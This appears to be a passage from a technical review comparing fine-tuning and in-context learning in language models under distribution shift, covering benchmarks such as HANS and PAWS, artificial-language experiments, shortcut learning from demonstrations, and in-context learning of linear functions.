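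The paraphrase test was close to useless. On QQP, only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat a rule that always gives the more common answer, and prompted OPT-30B averaged 42%. So the experiment can't explain the most striking result in favor of prompting, GPT-3's large lead over RoBERTa on PAWS.

Model size alone probably doesn't explain that result either. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on full datasets. The best score on the word-overlap part of HANS was 98.9%, but the best on PAWS-QQP among models that did well on QQP was 50.9%. Still, GPT-3's 73.7% on PAWS-QQP is only about 2 points above the 71.8% that Mosbach's group reports for always giving the more common answer.

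The same results show a limit of the OPT comparison. The best fine-tuned models reached only 70% and 71% on the other two parts of HANS, where the second sentence is a continuous stretch of the first or a complete grammatical unit within it. Mosbach's group tested only the word-overlap part, after preliminary experiments suggested that the others behaved similarly. That may be true of models trained on 16 examples, but large fine-tuned models eventually master only the word-overlap part.

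### Picking a checkpoint with shifted data

The choice of checkpoint matters because performance on HANS swings widely during fine-tuning. In some runs it changed abruptly after about 75 steps, and the last checkpoint often did well on HANS after training on RTE but poorly after training on MNLI. In-distribution accuracy does not reliably track these swings, so a developer who sees only in-distribution data may pick a bad checkpoint from a run that also produced a good one.

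Mosbach and colleagues concede that using the entire shifted test set to choose a checkpoint is unrealistic. They therefore tried choosing with 50 random examples from it, for a 13B model fine-tuned on 128 examples. Accuracy on those 50 correlated with accuracy on the full set at 0.99 during training, and was enough to separate the checkpoints that generalised from those that did not.

Fifty examples are enough to distinguish the checkpoints because their accuracies differ widely. If a checkpoint's true accuracy is 70%, its score on 50 random examples has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 points. That is precise enough to tell 80% from 50%, but not 72% from 69%.

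Choosing among fine-tuned models with 50 labelled examples from the shifted data may be unfair. That is about three times as many examples as the 16 the models learned from, and the shifted data are supposed to be unavailable. A developer who had these examples could train on some of them or use them as demonstrations. Prompting can also benefit from this kind of selection, since a prompt writer can try different demonstrations, orders and wordings, and keep whichever prompt does best on the same 50 examples.

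The OPT results suggest that choosing prompts by their accuracy on HANS could help a lot. Prompted with MNLI examples, the 30B model averaged 56.7% on HANS, and its best run reached 72.3%. With RTE examples, the average was 60.5% and the best 65.4%. The best prompt therefore beat the average by about 16 points with MNLI and 5 with RTE, while choosing fine-tuning checkpoints by their HANS accuracy added about 10 and 8. These gains are not strictly comparable, because the best prompt was chosen in hindsight on the full test set, and a developer could also choose among the ten fine-tuning runs. But they are large enough that a fair comparison has to let both methods use the shifted examples or neither.

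### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh and colleagues matched conditions more closely, but gave up natural language to do so. They adapted 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, to artificial languages that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. In one language, each "sentence" is a string of digits. One rule replaces a symbol with either "3 1" or "1 2 3", with equal probability. Other rules produce other short groups of digits in the same way, and higher-level rules determine the order of the groups. A string is grammatical if the rules can produce it.

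Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings, with no instructions. For fine-tuning, the experimenters made 50 passes through the strings and kept the result from the best pass. For prompting, they repeated the list of strings 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times in the prompt and kept the result from the best number of repetitions. Repetition hurt prompted models, which did worst when repeated strings took up space that new ones could have filled, so prompting has no equivalent of training for longer on the same data.

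The test was whether the model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones. The experimenters created the ungrammatical strings by adding, deleting or replacing a single digit, to make the test hard. The score is the chance that a random grammatical string ranks above a random ungrammatical one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the probabilities within one model and method. Comparing the probabilities directly would be misleading, because a prompt shifts all of them.

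Ghosh and colleagues fault the OPT study for lacking such a measure. This seems unfair, because Mosbach's group counted an answer as correct when the model gave the right label a higher probability than the wrong one, which is already a comparison within a single model and method.

Fine-tuning was clearly better than prompting in-distribution. With about 512 training strings, all the fine-tuned models scored above 0.99, regardless of size. Prompted models' scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well when prompted as when fine-tuned, but most models did not.

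The OOD tests used languages with one to five changed rules, so that "1 2 3" might become "1 3 2". Fine-tuning lost its advantage on these tests and did about as well as in-context learning. Both did well only on the nearest language, which had one changed rule.

This tie is weaker evidence than it appears. The rule changes are a form of concept shift, since a string can be ungrammatical in the language the model learned but grammatical in the one it is tested on. Neither the examples nor the pretraining data indicate which rules will change, so even a model that had learned the original language perfectly should do worse as the changes accumulate. The experiment therefore shows that neither method can make up for missing information, but the usual argument for prompting is that fine-tuning might damage information the model already has from pretraining, such as how people write slang.

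Fine-tuning and prompting scored about the same after the shift, but fine-tuning started higher, so it lost more. Awadalla and colleagues took essentially the same pattern as evidence that prompting is more robust, whereas Ghosh and colleagues describe it as equal OOD performance. So part of the dispute is over whether "robust" means scoring well after the shift or losing little to it.

Another of their tests favors fine-tuning outright. They kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that Qwen-2.5-7B had hardly ever seen in pretraining. Prompting did worst on these tokens, while fine-tuning was much less affected. A prompted model depends on what it learned about each token in pretraining, so a mismatch between pretraining and the task can hurt it in a way that further training can correct.

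### The natural-language check, and the problem of undertraining

When Ghosh and colleagues returned to natural language, fine-tuning and in-context learning no longer tied OOD. They adapted models to some of the genres in MNLI, and fine-tuning did better both on those genres and on others. They attribute this to the dataset, for two reasons. Changing the genre made no visible difference to how the methods compared, so it may not have been much of a shift, and Qwen-2.5-7B did so well that they suspect it had seen MNLI in pretraining.

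Those suspicions are reasonable, but they leave the claim of equal robustness supported only by results from artificial languages. The check doesn't help the case for prompting either. The paper still recommends prompting for OOD use, on the grounds that it leaves the model's general understanding intact, but none of its experiments show that this produced better OOD results.

The artificial-language experiments give some support to their criticism that Yin's and Awadalla's groups stopped fine-tuning too early. In those experiments, fine-tuning worked best after a median of 7.5 passes for Llama 2, 12 for OPT and 37 for Llama 3, so a limit of one or even five passes would have understated what it can do.

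But the number of passes is a poor measure of how much a model was trained. Mosbach's group processed 32 examples at a time, so 40 passes through 16 examples took only 40 weight updates. Two passes through SQuAD, which has tens of thousands of questions, take thousands of updates. The criticism is therefore stronger against Yin's 1,600 examples, especially since some of those models got worse, than against models trained on all of SQuAD. It may apply to the runs with few SQuAD examples, but those runs had the highest effective robustness among the fine-tuned models. Longer training would probably have raised their scores, but not necessarily their effective robustness.

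Better training methods can matter as much as longer training. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) developed a fixed recipe for fine-tuning on 20 to 70 examples. It trains a small set of numbers that scale the model's internal activity, and it adds terms to the loss that penalise wrong answers and correct for answer length. When they trained all the weights of a 3-billion-weight model, the extra terms alone raised accuracy from 60.7% to 63.3%. The full recipe outperformed prompting with models 16 times larger. These results show that off-the-shelf fine-tuning can be a weak baseline, but the experiments did not include a distribution shift, and the starting model, T0, had already trained on many other tasks written as prompts.

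### What would settle it

A decisive comparison would test both prompting and fine-tuning on one current model that is good at learning from prompts. Nearly all the evidence for equal robustness comes from models that are not good at this. OPT had to reach 30 billion parameters to do better than chance on HANS, and the newest models in the artificial-language study date from 2024. The strongest commercial models are hard to compare this way. Mosbach's group, for example, left out GPT-3 because OpenAI offered fine-tuning without disclosing how it worked.

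It would be fairer to give both methods the same pool of examples and let each use as many as help it than to make both use the same number. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on QNLI, a question-answering dataset recast as yes-or-no problems, fell from 78.0% with 256 demonstrations to 66.7% with 1,024. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) describes a case where three demonstrations did as well as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving with more data and prompting declined. Fixing the number at three would therefore favor prompting, and fixing it at several thousand would favor fine-tuning. Results should also be reported for pools of several sizes.

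Experimenters who tune the learning rate, training length and checkpoint should also put equal work into the wording, selection and order of the demonstrations. They should make all these choices first with in-distribution data, then again with a small, fixed set of shifted examples that both methods can use. Comparing the two rounds would show how much of any advantage depends on seeing the shift in advance.

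The tests need to cover several kinds of shift because the results so far differ by kind. Prompting looks strong on new text sources and on deductions from new facts, while fine-tuning looks strong on unfamiliar tokens and on part of HANS. The tests also need to be hard enough to reveal a difference in robustness. Gupta and colleagues identified 14 common pairings of training and out-of-distribution test data on which at least one fine-tuned model scored over 90% in-distribution and lost no more than 3 points under shift, so a tie on those pairings would be weak evidence that the two methods are equally robust. Using text written after the model's pretraining would reduce the risk that the "new" data are familiar to it.

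Studies should report accuracy before and after the shift, not only effective robustness. Yuan and colleagues found that as fine-tuned models improved on MNLI, their accuracy on some shifted inference tests first fell and then rose. A straight trend line fitted to such results would give a misleading prediction of a prompted model's accuracy after the shift.

No study from 2026 appears to meet all these conditions. Ghosh and colleagues come closest. They used the same models and data and the best training length for each run, but they did little other tuning, trained every weight in all cases and used only models without instruction training. Other recent work has moved towards combining the methods. *Contrast Matters* (2026) examines four open models fine-tuned with labelled examples in their context, using eight test sets. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from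 relevant demonstrations, while those trained with closely related examples copied labels from the context and did worse when no close match was available. Mixing the two kinds of example in training restored accuracy whether or not the prompt contained a close match. For models trained this way, robustness depends on the combination of training examples and prompt, which a comparison between fine-tuning and prompting would miss.

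## Do prompted models pick up shortcuts from their examples?

A prompted model's answers depend on its demonstrations as well as its weights, and demonstrations can contain the same accidental patterns as a training set. A model that follows such a pattern will fail on queries where the pattern doesn't hold. The case for prompting rests on leaving the pretrained weights unchanged, but that doesn't prevent this kind of failure.

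Suppose a prompt contains eight labelled film reviews, and only the four positive ones mention the director. The rules "positive if the reviewer liked the film" and "positive if the review mentions the director" both fit every example. Only a query for which the rules give different answers, such as a negative review that mentions the director, can show which one the model is using.

| Query | If the reviewer liked it | If it mentions the director |
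|---|---|---|
| "Ruiz directs with wit and warmth." | Positive | Positive |
| "Dull from the first scene to the last." | Negative | Negative |
| "Ruiz wastes a fine cast." | Negative | Positive |
| "Warm, funny and beautifully acted." | Positive | Negative |

If the test reviews follow the same pattern as the demonstrations, they all resemble the top two rows, and a model could score 100% with either rule. The bottom two rows show the groups missing from the prompt, and the director rule gets both wrong.

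A learner can't tell from the demonstrations which rule is right, so it has to rely on whichever it found more plausible beforehand. A single counterexample should help a lot. If the learner assumes that one label in ten is wrong, a negative review that mentions the director has a probability of 0.9 under the first rule and 0.1 under the second. Each such review therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the first rule by nine. Real models respond less strongly to counterexamples than this.

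### Which rule a model prefers

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), whose lead author also led the comparison of GPT-3 with RoBERTa, built ambiguous prompts like this from real datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, labelled "0" or "1", in which the intended feature (the one the dataset was designed for) always agreed with a competing feature, such as the length of the text. They then tested two versions of GPT-3 on 1,200 examples in which the two features disagreed. The table shows the percentage of the time each version followed the intended feature, averaged over the competing features.

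| Task | davinci (original) | text-davinci-002 (trained to follow instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 31.9 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 38.2 | 73.4 |

Both models strongly preferred sentiment, so they would probably have ignored the director in the invented prompt. But on the two tasks with pairs of texts, davinci usually used the competing feature. When the label could depend either on whether one sentence implied the other or on the genre of the text, it used the genre 88.5% of the time. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 did better because its instruction training may have included similar tasks.

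These percentages measure preferences, not errors, since a user could have intended either feature. A score near 50%, as on toxic comments, is also hard to interpret because the models may have had no preference between the features or may have been guessing.

Grammar tasks avoid the first problem because the rules of English determine which answer is right. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models on two tasks, with up to eight demonstrations of each. One task was to turn a statement into a question, so that "The critics near the door have liked the film" becomes "Have the critics near the door liked the film?" A model could learn to move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or to move whichever auxiliary comes first. Both rules fit the demonstrations, but only the grammatical one works on "The critics who have seen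 the film haven't liked it", where the main auxiliary is "haven't".

The other task was to put past-tense sentences into the present. In the demonstrations, the nouns in each sentence were either all singular or all plural, so a model could get the verb right by matching it to either the subject or the nearest noun. The test included sentences like "The critic near the actors praised the film", where matching the nearest noun gives the wrong verb form.

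Eight of the ten models learned both tasks in-distribution, but their accuracy on the shifted sentences varied widely, and size did not explain the differences well. CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) clearly beat Llama 2 (70 billion) on questions and about matched it on tense. Code made up an estimated 20% of CodeLlama's pretraining data and 4% of Llama 2's. The best of the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models was code-davinci-002, which OpenAI also trained on a large amount of code. Mueller and colleagues suggest that training on code helps models learn to track nested structure, which grammar also requires.

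This evidence is only correlational. CodeLlama is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens, and the version in the experiment was also trained to follow instructions. Llama 2 was compressed to fit on one processor. The figures for OpenAI's models are estimates because OpenAI did not publish the details. The study also found that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning on human feedback, performed worse on the shifted sentences than comparable models without that training, though Mueller and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

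The mistakes suggest that some shortcuts do not come from the demonstrations. On the question task, models that made mistakes usually moved whichever auxiliary was affirmative, such as "have" instead of "haven't". Half the verbs in the demonstrations were negative, so nothing in the prompt supported that rule. It may reflect how rarely questions begin with a negative verb in ordinary text. Prompting does not change the model's weights, so biases like this remain, along with everything useful the model learned in pretraining.

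### Shortcuts that exist only in the prompt

Showing that a model learned a shortcut from its demonstrations requires a pattern that pretraining is unlikely to have taught it. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted such patterns in prompts with four demonstrations. They added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the end of every demonstration with one particular label. They then added the same trigger to test examples with the other label, which a model would get wrong if it had linked the trigger to the first label.

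The table shows results for Meta's OPT models on film reviews (SST-2) and product reviews (CR). The losses are in percentage points.

| OPT size | Film reviews, normal accuracy | Loss, word | Loss, sentence | Product reviews, normal accuracy | Loss, word | Loss, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 90.1 | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1 | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| 2.7B | 86.1 | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3 | 3.8 | 58.6 |
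| 6.7B | 93.5 | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| 13B | 96.0 | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3 | 24.4 | 34.6 |

Two controls suggest that the trigger's meaning did not cause the large losses in accuracy. When the triggers were only in the demonstrations, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in all but one case, where it rose by 6. When they were only in the test reviews, it changed by less than 4 points. The large losses appeared only when the triggers were in both, so the models must have learned the association from the prompt.

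Tang and colleagues used only the ten prompts that did best on normal data, so choosing demonstrations by in-distribution accuracy does not remove the problem. However, they put the trigger at the end of each text, right before the label, which was the most harmful position. A random position did the least damage. Rewriting the texts in a Shakespearean or biblical style also created a shortcut, and real data could easily contain such differences in style.

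They conclude that larger models rely on shortcuts more, but their results support this only in some tests. The table shows the trend for the added word, mainly because of the 13B model. On product reviews with the added sentence, however, the 13B model lost the least. It also lost less than the 1.3B model in all four tests that involved extracting a film director's name or a departure date from a text.

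Prompted models may pick up shortcuts in some tests because a model that learns more from its demonstrations can also learn more of the accidental patterns in them. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested how far models follow demonstrations that contradict what they already know. They reversed every label in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa, but scored the answers against the correct labels. Averaged over several tasks, text-davinci-002's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% because it usually followed the reversed labels. The accuracy of small models barely changed.

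One demonstration can be enough to cause problems. When Tang and colleagues used eight demonstrations, a trigger in one of them did more damage than a trigger in four. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, similarly found that a single demonstration of the wrong rule substantially lowered performance on tasks where the model has to infer a rule from the prompt. They could detect both the right and the wrong rule in the models' intermediate layers. Disabling a few attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, improved performance by more than 10%. However, a wrong demonstration is a different problem from a shortcut, where every label is correct. Disabling attention heads is also not an option for someone who only writes prompts.

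### Correcting the model through the prompt

Si and colleagues tested two ways a developer could counter a suspected shortcut, which were adding counterexamples and describing the task in the prompt. For the counterexamples, they replaced half of the 16 demonstrations with examples in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the intended one. In the sentence-pair task, this raised davinci's use of the intended feature over genre from 11.5% to 53.4%. When the competing feature was word overlap, counterexamples raised text-davinci-002's use of the intended feature from 60.8% to 73.1%, and an instruction describing the task raised it to 70.9%. On toxic comments, neither method got text-davinci-002 much above 60%.

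The models do improve, but far less than the demonstrations justify. For the learner that expects one label in ten to be wrong, eight counterexamples would multiply the odds by 9⁸, or about 43 million. Either the models weigh evidence very differently from this learner, or they have trouble recognising some of the features.

Si and colleagues also tried to make the models follow the competing feature, which shows how hard a preference can be to change. When eight of the 16 demonstrations showed that the final punctuation mark, not sentiment, determined the label, text-davinci-002 still followed sentiment 98% of the time. But when the competing feature was whether a review was about a film or a restaurant, the same kind of evidence reduced its use of sentiment from 92.4% to 0.7%.

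This model ignored eight counterexamples about punctuation but followed reversed labels in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Reversing the labels changes only what each label means, so sentiment is still the relevant feature, while the punctuation test required the model to stop using sentiment altogether. A strong preference for the usual feature therefore protects a model from many shortcuts but makes it hard to use for an unusual task. To get more control over which feature a model uses, researchers have tried selecting or rewriting demonstrations and meta-training with spurious features.

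Another option is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the demonstrations include intermediate steps and the model writes its own before it answers. Mueller and colleagues tried it with steps that named the parts of each sentence, in either English or Python code. On the question task, it tended to raise in-distribution accuracy without improving accuracy on the shifted sentences. On the tense task, the English steps lowered both accuracies, while the code steps lowered only accuracy on the shifted sentences. A developer who tested only on sentences like the demonstrations could have adopted a prompt that made the model less robust.

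They also tested the models on HANS, the sentence-pair test for shortcuts, using demonstrations from MNLI. The shortcuts always give the answer "yes", so they fail on pairs where the right answer is "no". The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the ten models.

| Model | "Yes" pairs, plain prompt | "Yes" pairs, written steps | "No" pairs, plain prompt | "No" pairs, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
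| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 56 | 99 | 82 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) | 72 | 97 | 91 | 57 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 97 | 64 | 58 |
| Llama 2 | 94 | 98 | 68 | 51 |
| CodeLlama | 89 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

Adding written steps to the prompt lowered accuracy on the "no" pairs for eight of the ten models, and pretraining on code gave no clear advantage here. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the steps made models rely more on the shortcuts. But every pair in HANS has one of the features that the shortcuts respond to, so a model that always answered "yes" would get the same scores as one that used the shortcuts. GPT-3's scores of 99% on the "yes" pairs and 2% on the "no" pairs look more like the result of answering "yes" regardless of the sentences. Also, the steps in the prompt only labelled subjects, verbs and objects, without comparing the meanings of the two sentences.

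With the plain prompt, GPT-4 averaged 94% on the word-overlap part of HANS but only about 74% on each of the other two parts. The best of the large fine-tuned models that Gupta and colleagues tested were also much weaker on those two parts than on word overlap. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that the difficulty did not come from changing the weights.

### When only the source of the text changes

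The main evidence that large prompted models are robust to a mismatch between demonstrations and queries comes from another experiment by Wei and colleagues. They gave four InstructGPT models demonstrations from one dataset of film reviews, Rotten Tomatoes, and tested them on another, SST-2. The labels were arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", so the models had to learn what each label meant from the demonstrations. The table shows percentage accuracy on SST-2.

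| Model, smallest to largest | Demonstrations from SST-2 | Demonstrations from Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 80 | 44 |
| text-babbage-001 | 91 | 61 |
| text-curie-001 | 94 | 90 |
| text-davinci-001 | 93 | 92 |

The smallest model lost 36 points, while the largest lost 1. With 100 test reviews, the standard error on a score of 93% is about 2.6 points, so the experiment could have missed a small loss but not a large one. Larger models were more robust in this test, the opposite of the trend Tang and colleagues reported.

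The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. The first experiment moved from one set of film reviews to another, which is a mild shift, with no shortcut designed to work in one set and fail in the other. The larger models learned that the labels stood for good and bad reviews, and that rule applied equally well to both sets. Tang and colleagues added a second rule that fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test inputs. A model that is good at learning from prompts can therefore do well in the first experiment and badly in the second.

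### What carries over to newer models

Most of these models are now several generations old. The clearest recent evidence comes from *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025), which tested four models on nine formal tasks, such as reversing a string or recognising a pattern in one. According to Joshua Berkowitz's 2025 summary of the study, prompts contained up to 100 demonstrations, and each task had five test sets, each further from the demonstrations' distribution than the last.

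More demonstrations raised accuracy and reduced the differences between models and prompt styles, but they did little to protect against the shift. Chain-of-thought prompts often achieved the best score on a task but were among the most sensitive to the shift, much as Mueller and colleagues had found. De Wynter concludes that models pick up regularities in the prompt instead of learning the task in a way that generalises.

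That conclusion may be too broad. Accuracy averaged over tasks declined only slightly as the distribution shift grew. The sharp drops were on particular tasks, such as reversing strings, where average accuracy was 61%, compared with 94% on pattern matching. A model that is bad at handling strings one character at a time could fail on reversal without having learned any shortcut. The tasks also had little in common with ordinary text, where a model can use much more of what it learned in pretraining.

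*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* uses natural text but does not test in-context learning. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on real users' prompts from one period, region or group of users and tested them on prompts from another. They report an average "loss" of 73%, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the model lost to a copy trained on prompts from the same source as the test, with GPT-4o as the judge.

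The loss rate was 44% for shifts over time, against a win rate of 37%, and about 88% for shifts between regions and groups of users. The loss rate did not closely follow the measured size of the shift. Groups of users differed less than time periods did on the study's main measure, yet their loss rate was twice as high. One likely reason is that the two models' training data overlapped in the tests over time. The study shows that people in different places write very different prompts, so demonstrations written for one population may not resemble another's queries. It does not establish how much this would affect a prompted model.

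Some of the older findings no longer apply. Si and colleagues treated a limit of about 16 demonstrations as a basic constraint, but current models accept thousands. The higher limit matters when some of the available examples contradict the shortcut. If 95% of them fit it, eight random demonstrations have a 66% chance of including no counterexample, whereas 1,000 would include about 50. A longer prompt does not help if the shortcut fits every available example. The grammar results are also dated, since GPT-4 already scored about 97% on the question task with a code prompt, even when the names in the code were misleading. The HANS scores are also weak evidence about newer models that developers have trained to reason before answering.

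The ambiguity in the examples remains whichever model is used. A newer model may well apply the intended rule more often, especially on familiar tasks such as sentiment, but that has to be measured.

The strongest evidence here shows that demonstrations can mislead a prompted model, but not that they mislead it as much as the same examples would mislead a fine-tuned one. A useful test would compare prompting and fine-tuning on one current model, using the same examples and a shortcut that fits 80%, 95% or 100% of them. It should include both natural shortcuts, such as writing style, and planted ones. It should also include both a familiar task and an invented one with arbitrary labels, so that the model can't always rely on its earlier training.

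The experimenters should run each version with and without written reasoning, repeat Tang and colleagues' two controls, and report accuracy for each of the four groups. With 1,000 test items per group, the difference between two accuracies near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 points for 100 items. If the prompted model did much better than the fine-tuned one on the groups where the shortcut fails, frozen weights would offer real protection against shortcuts. If the two did equally badly, prompting's advantage would be limited to other kinds of shift.

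## Can in-context learning go beyond the tasks seen in pretraining?

A prompted model may look robust only because its pretraining already covered the test data. That could be why GPT-3 did equally well on new text sources whether or not its demonstrations came from them. To test prompts unlike anything in pretraining, researchers have mostly used small models whose training data they control completely.

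### Recognising a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways demonstrations can help a model, task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify the required task from among those it can already do. In task learning, it uses them to learn a relation between inputs and labels that it did not learn in pretraining.

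To separate task recognition from task learning, Pan and colleagues changed the labels in prompts for 16 classification datasets and tested several sizes of GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT. In one condition, they gave each demonstration a random label from the usual set. The pairing of texts and labels then carried no information, so any accuracy above chance had to come from recognition. In another, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for every prompt, so the model had to use the pairing.

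With random labels and eight demonstrations, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points, but larger models and more demonstrations barely improved on that. With abstract labels, small models did worse, while the accuracy of large ones rose with size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT did as well with abstract labels as with normal ones. The improvement was smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment.

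Pan and colleagues concede that this apparent task learning could be an advanced form of task recognition. A model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to work out that "1" stands for praise.

### The laboratory setting

Garg and colleagues removed this ambiguity by training a model only on numbers. For each training sequence, they drew a random linear function of 20 numbers, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. For example, with only two numbers and weights of 3 and −1, the input (2, 4) gives the output 2. The sequence listed inputs with their outputs, and the model had to predict each output from the pairs before it. This is meta-training, because the function changes with every sequence and the model can succeed only by learning from its context. In these experiments, it was also the model's only pretraining.

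The model had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but only 9.5 million parameters. Its error on new linear functions was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of 1. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, is exact from 20 demonstrations onwards, the minimum needed to determine the function's 20 weights.

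Memorisation can't explain this result. The model was trained on 32 million functions, but answering with the best match among them would give an error of about 0.2, which is higher than the model's actual error. A model trained on only 10,000 functions did about as well, although the best match among those would give an error of about 0.5.

Garg and colleagues then changed the prompts without retraining the model. Least squares would still be exact in every row of the table.

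| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| Function's weights doubled | 0.0016 |
| Function's weights tripled | 0.028 |
| Demonstrations confined to one region, query usually outside it | 0.004 |
| Inputs cut to a third | 0.30 |
| Inputs doubled | 0.043 |
| Inputs tripled | 0.58 |

Tripling either the weights or the inputs triples the outputs, but the error was about 20 times higher with tripled inputs than with tripled weights. The model had learned a procedure that matches least squares on inputs like those in its training, but not on inputs of every size.

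### Why changes to the inputs do more damage

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, explain this weakness with a much simpler model. It has one layer of linear attention, a stripped-down version of the operation that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. They prove that, from a suitable starting point, training on random linear functions leads this model to a fixed formula. When each input is a single number and the sequences are long, the formula works as follows:

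1. Multiply each demonstration's input by its output, and average the results.
2. Divide by the average squared input during pretraining, which the model has stored in its weights.
3. Multiply by the query.

Suppose the function is y = 3x and the average squared input in pretraining was 1. If the inputs in the prompt have the same average square, the products of x and y average 3. The model divides this by 1 and correctly answers 3x. If the inputs are twice as large, their average square is 4 and the products average 12. The model still divides by 1, so it answers 12x. Least squares would divide by 4, the average square in the prompt, and answer 3x. In general, inputs that are c times larger make the model's answer c² times too large.

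The same formula shows that function weights far outside the range seen in training do no harm, as long as the prompt is long and the demonstrations' inputs resemble those in pretraining. The query can also come from a different distribution, because it enters only in the last step. If the function isn't linear, the model gives the best linear approximation to it.

Zhang and colleagues prove that varying the spread of the inputs from one pretraining sequence to the next does not fix the one-layer model, because it can store only one divisor. In their example, the average squared input follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. Sequences with large inputs produce the largest errors and dominate the loss, which raises the best single divisor to 3. On a sequence whose average squared input is 1, the model's answer is then a third of the correct size.

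Larger models do better. GPT-2-style models that Zhang and colleagues trained on inputs with a fixed spread handled moderate variation but failed when the test inputs had four or nine times the variance. Training on varied inputs helped, though the models still did worse than least squares at nine times the variance. Results from Garg and colleagues also suggest that the formula greatly exaggerates the problem for deeper models. With long prompts, it would give an error of at least 9 when the inputs are doubled, but they measured 0.043.

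Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the inputs instead of stretching them. They centred each of the ten input coordinates on 0 in pretraining, then on 2 for a "mild" shift and on 4 for a "severe" one. Even the mild shift moves a typical input from about 3 units from the origin to about 7. A GPT-2-style model got worse gradually under the mild shift, while a simpler network that treats the demonstrations as an unordered set became erratic. Under the severe shift, where inputs are typically 13 units from the origin, neither could learn from its demonstrations.

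Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also found that the models' ranking on familiar prompts did not predict their ranking on shifted ones. The shifted prompts contain inputs that almost never occur in training, so the training loss hardly depends on how a model handles them. Two models can therefore both be nearly perfect in-distribution and behave quite differently on the shifted prompts.

### When the kind of function is new

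In all these tests, the right answer was still a linear function. In *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one GPT-2-style model on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (which square each input before weighting it) and one on small neural networks, then tested each on the other two kinds of function. Given enough demonstrations, each model did about as well as the best-fitting function of the kind it was trained on.

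For example, suppose a model pretrained only on straight lines through the origin is given demonstrations from y = x², with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 1, 4 and 9. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 36/14, or about 2.57, so for an input of 4 the model would answer about 10.3 instead of the correct 16. More demonstrations would change the slope, but the model would still fit a straight line.

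The errors support this interpretation. When the models trained on linear and quadratic functions were tested on a new kind of function, their error peaked at exactly 20 demonstrations. The error of linear regression also peaks when the number of examples equals the number of weights. Training on more linear functions, up to a million, did not improve performance on the other two kinds.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three kinds of function and tested it on four new kinds, such as cubic functions. On each, it did about as well as the best of the three specialized models, which was always the one trained on neural networks. They call this the low-test-error preference, meaning that the model favors the pretraining functions with the lowest error on the demonstrations in the prompt. "Test error" here means error on those demonstrations, not on the query. The model also favors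 functions that were paired in pretraining with inputs similar to those in the prompt.

Something similar happens with text. Wang and colleagues gave a language model sentences that it could classify by sentiment, topic or location, with meaningless strings as labels. With more demonstrations, the model's answers increasingly followed whichever criterion matched the labels. All three criteria are common in ordinary text, so the model only had to select one.

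The case for this preference rests mainly on Wang and colleagues' simulations, because their theorem about it is less convincing. The theorem treats a prediction as a weighted average of pretraining functions and shows when the demonstrations shift weight from one function to another. But one of its assumptions, which they call mild, can't literally hold for inputs with more than one coordinate. This assumption requires the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix xxᵀ to be at least 1 for every input x, but the matrix has rank one, so its smallest eigenvalue is 0.

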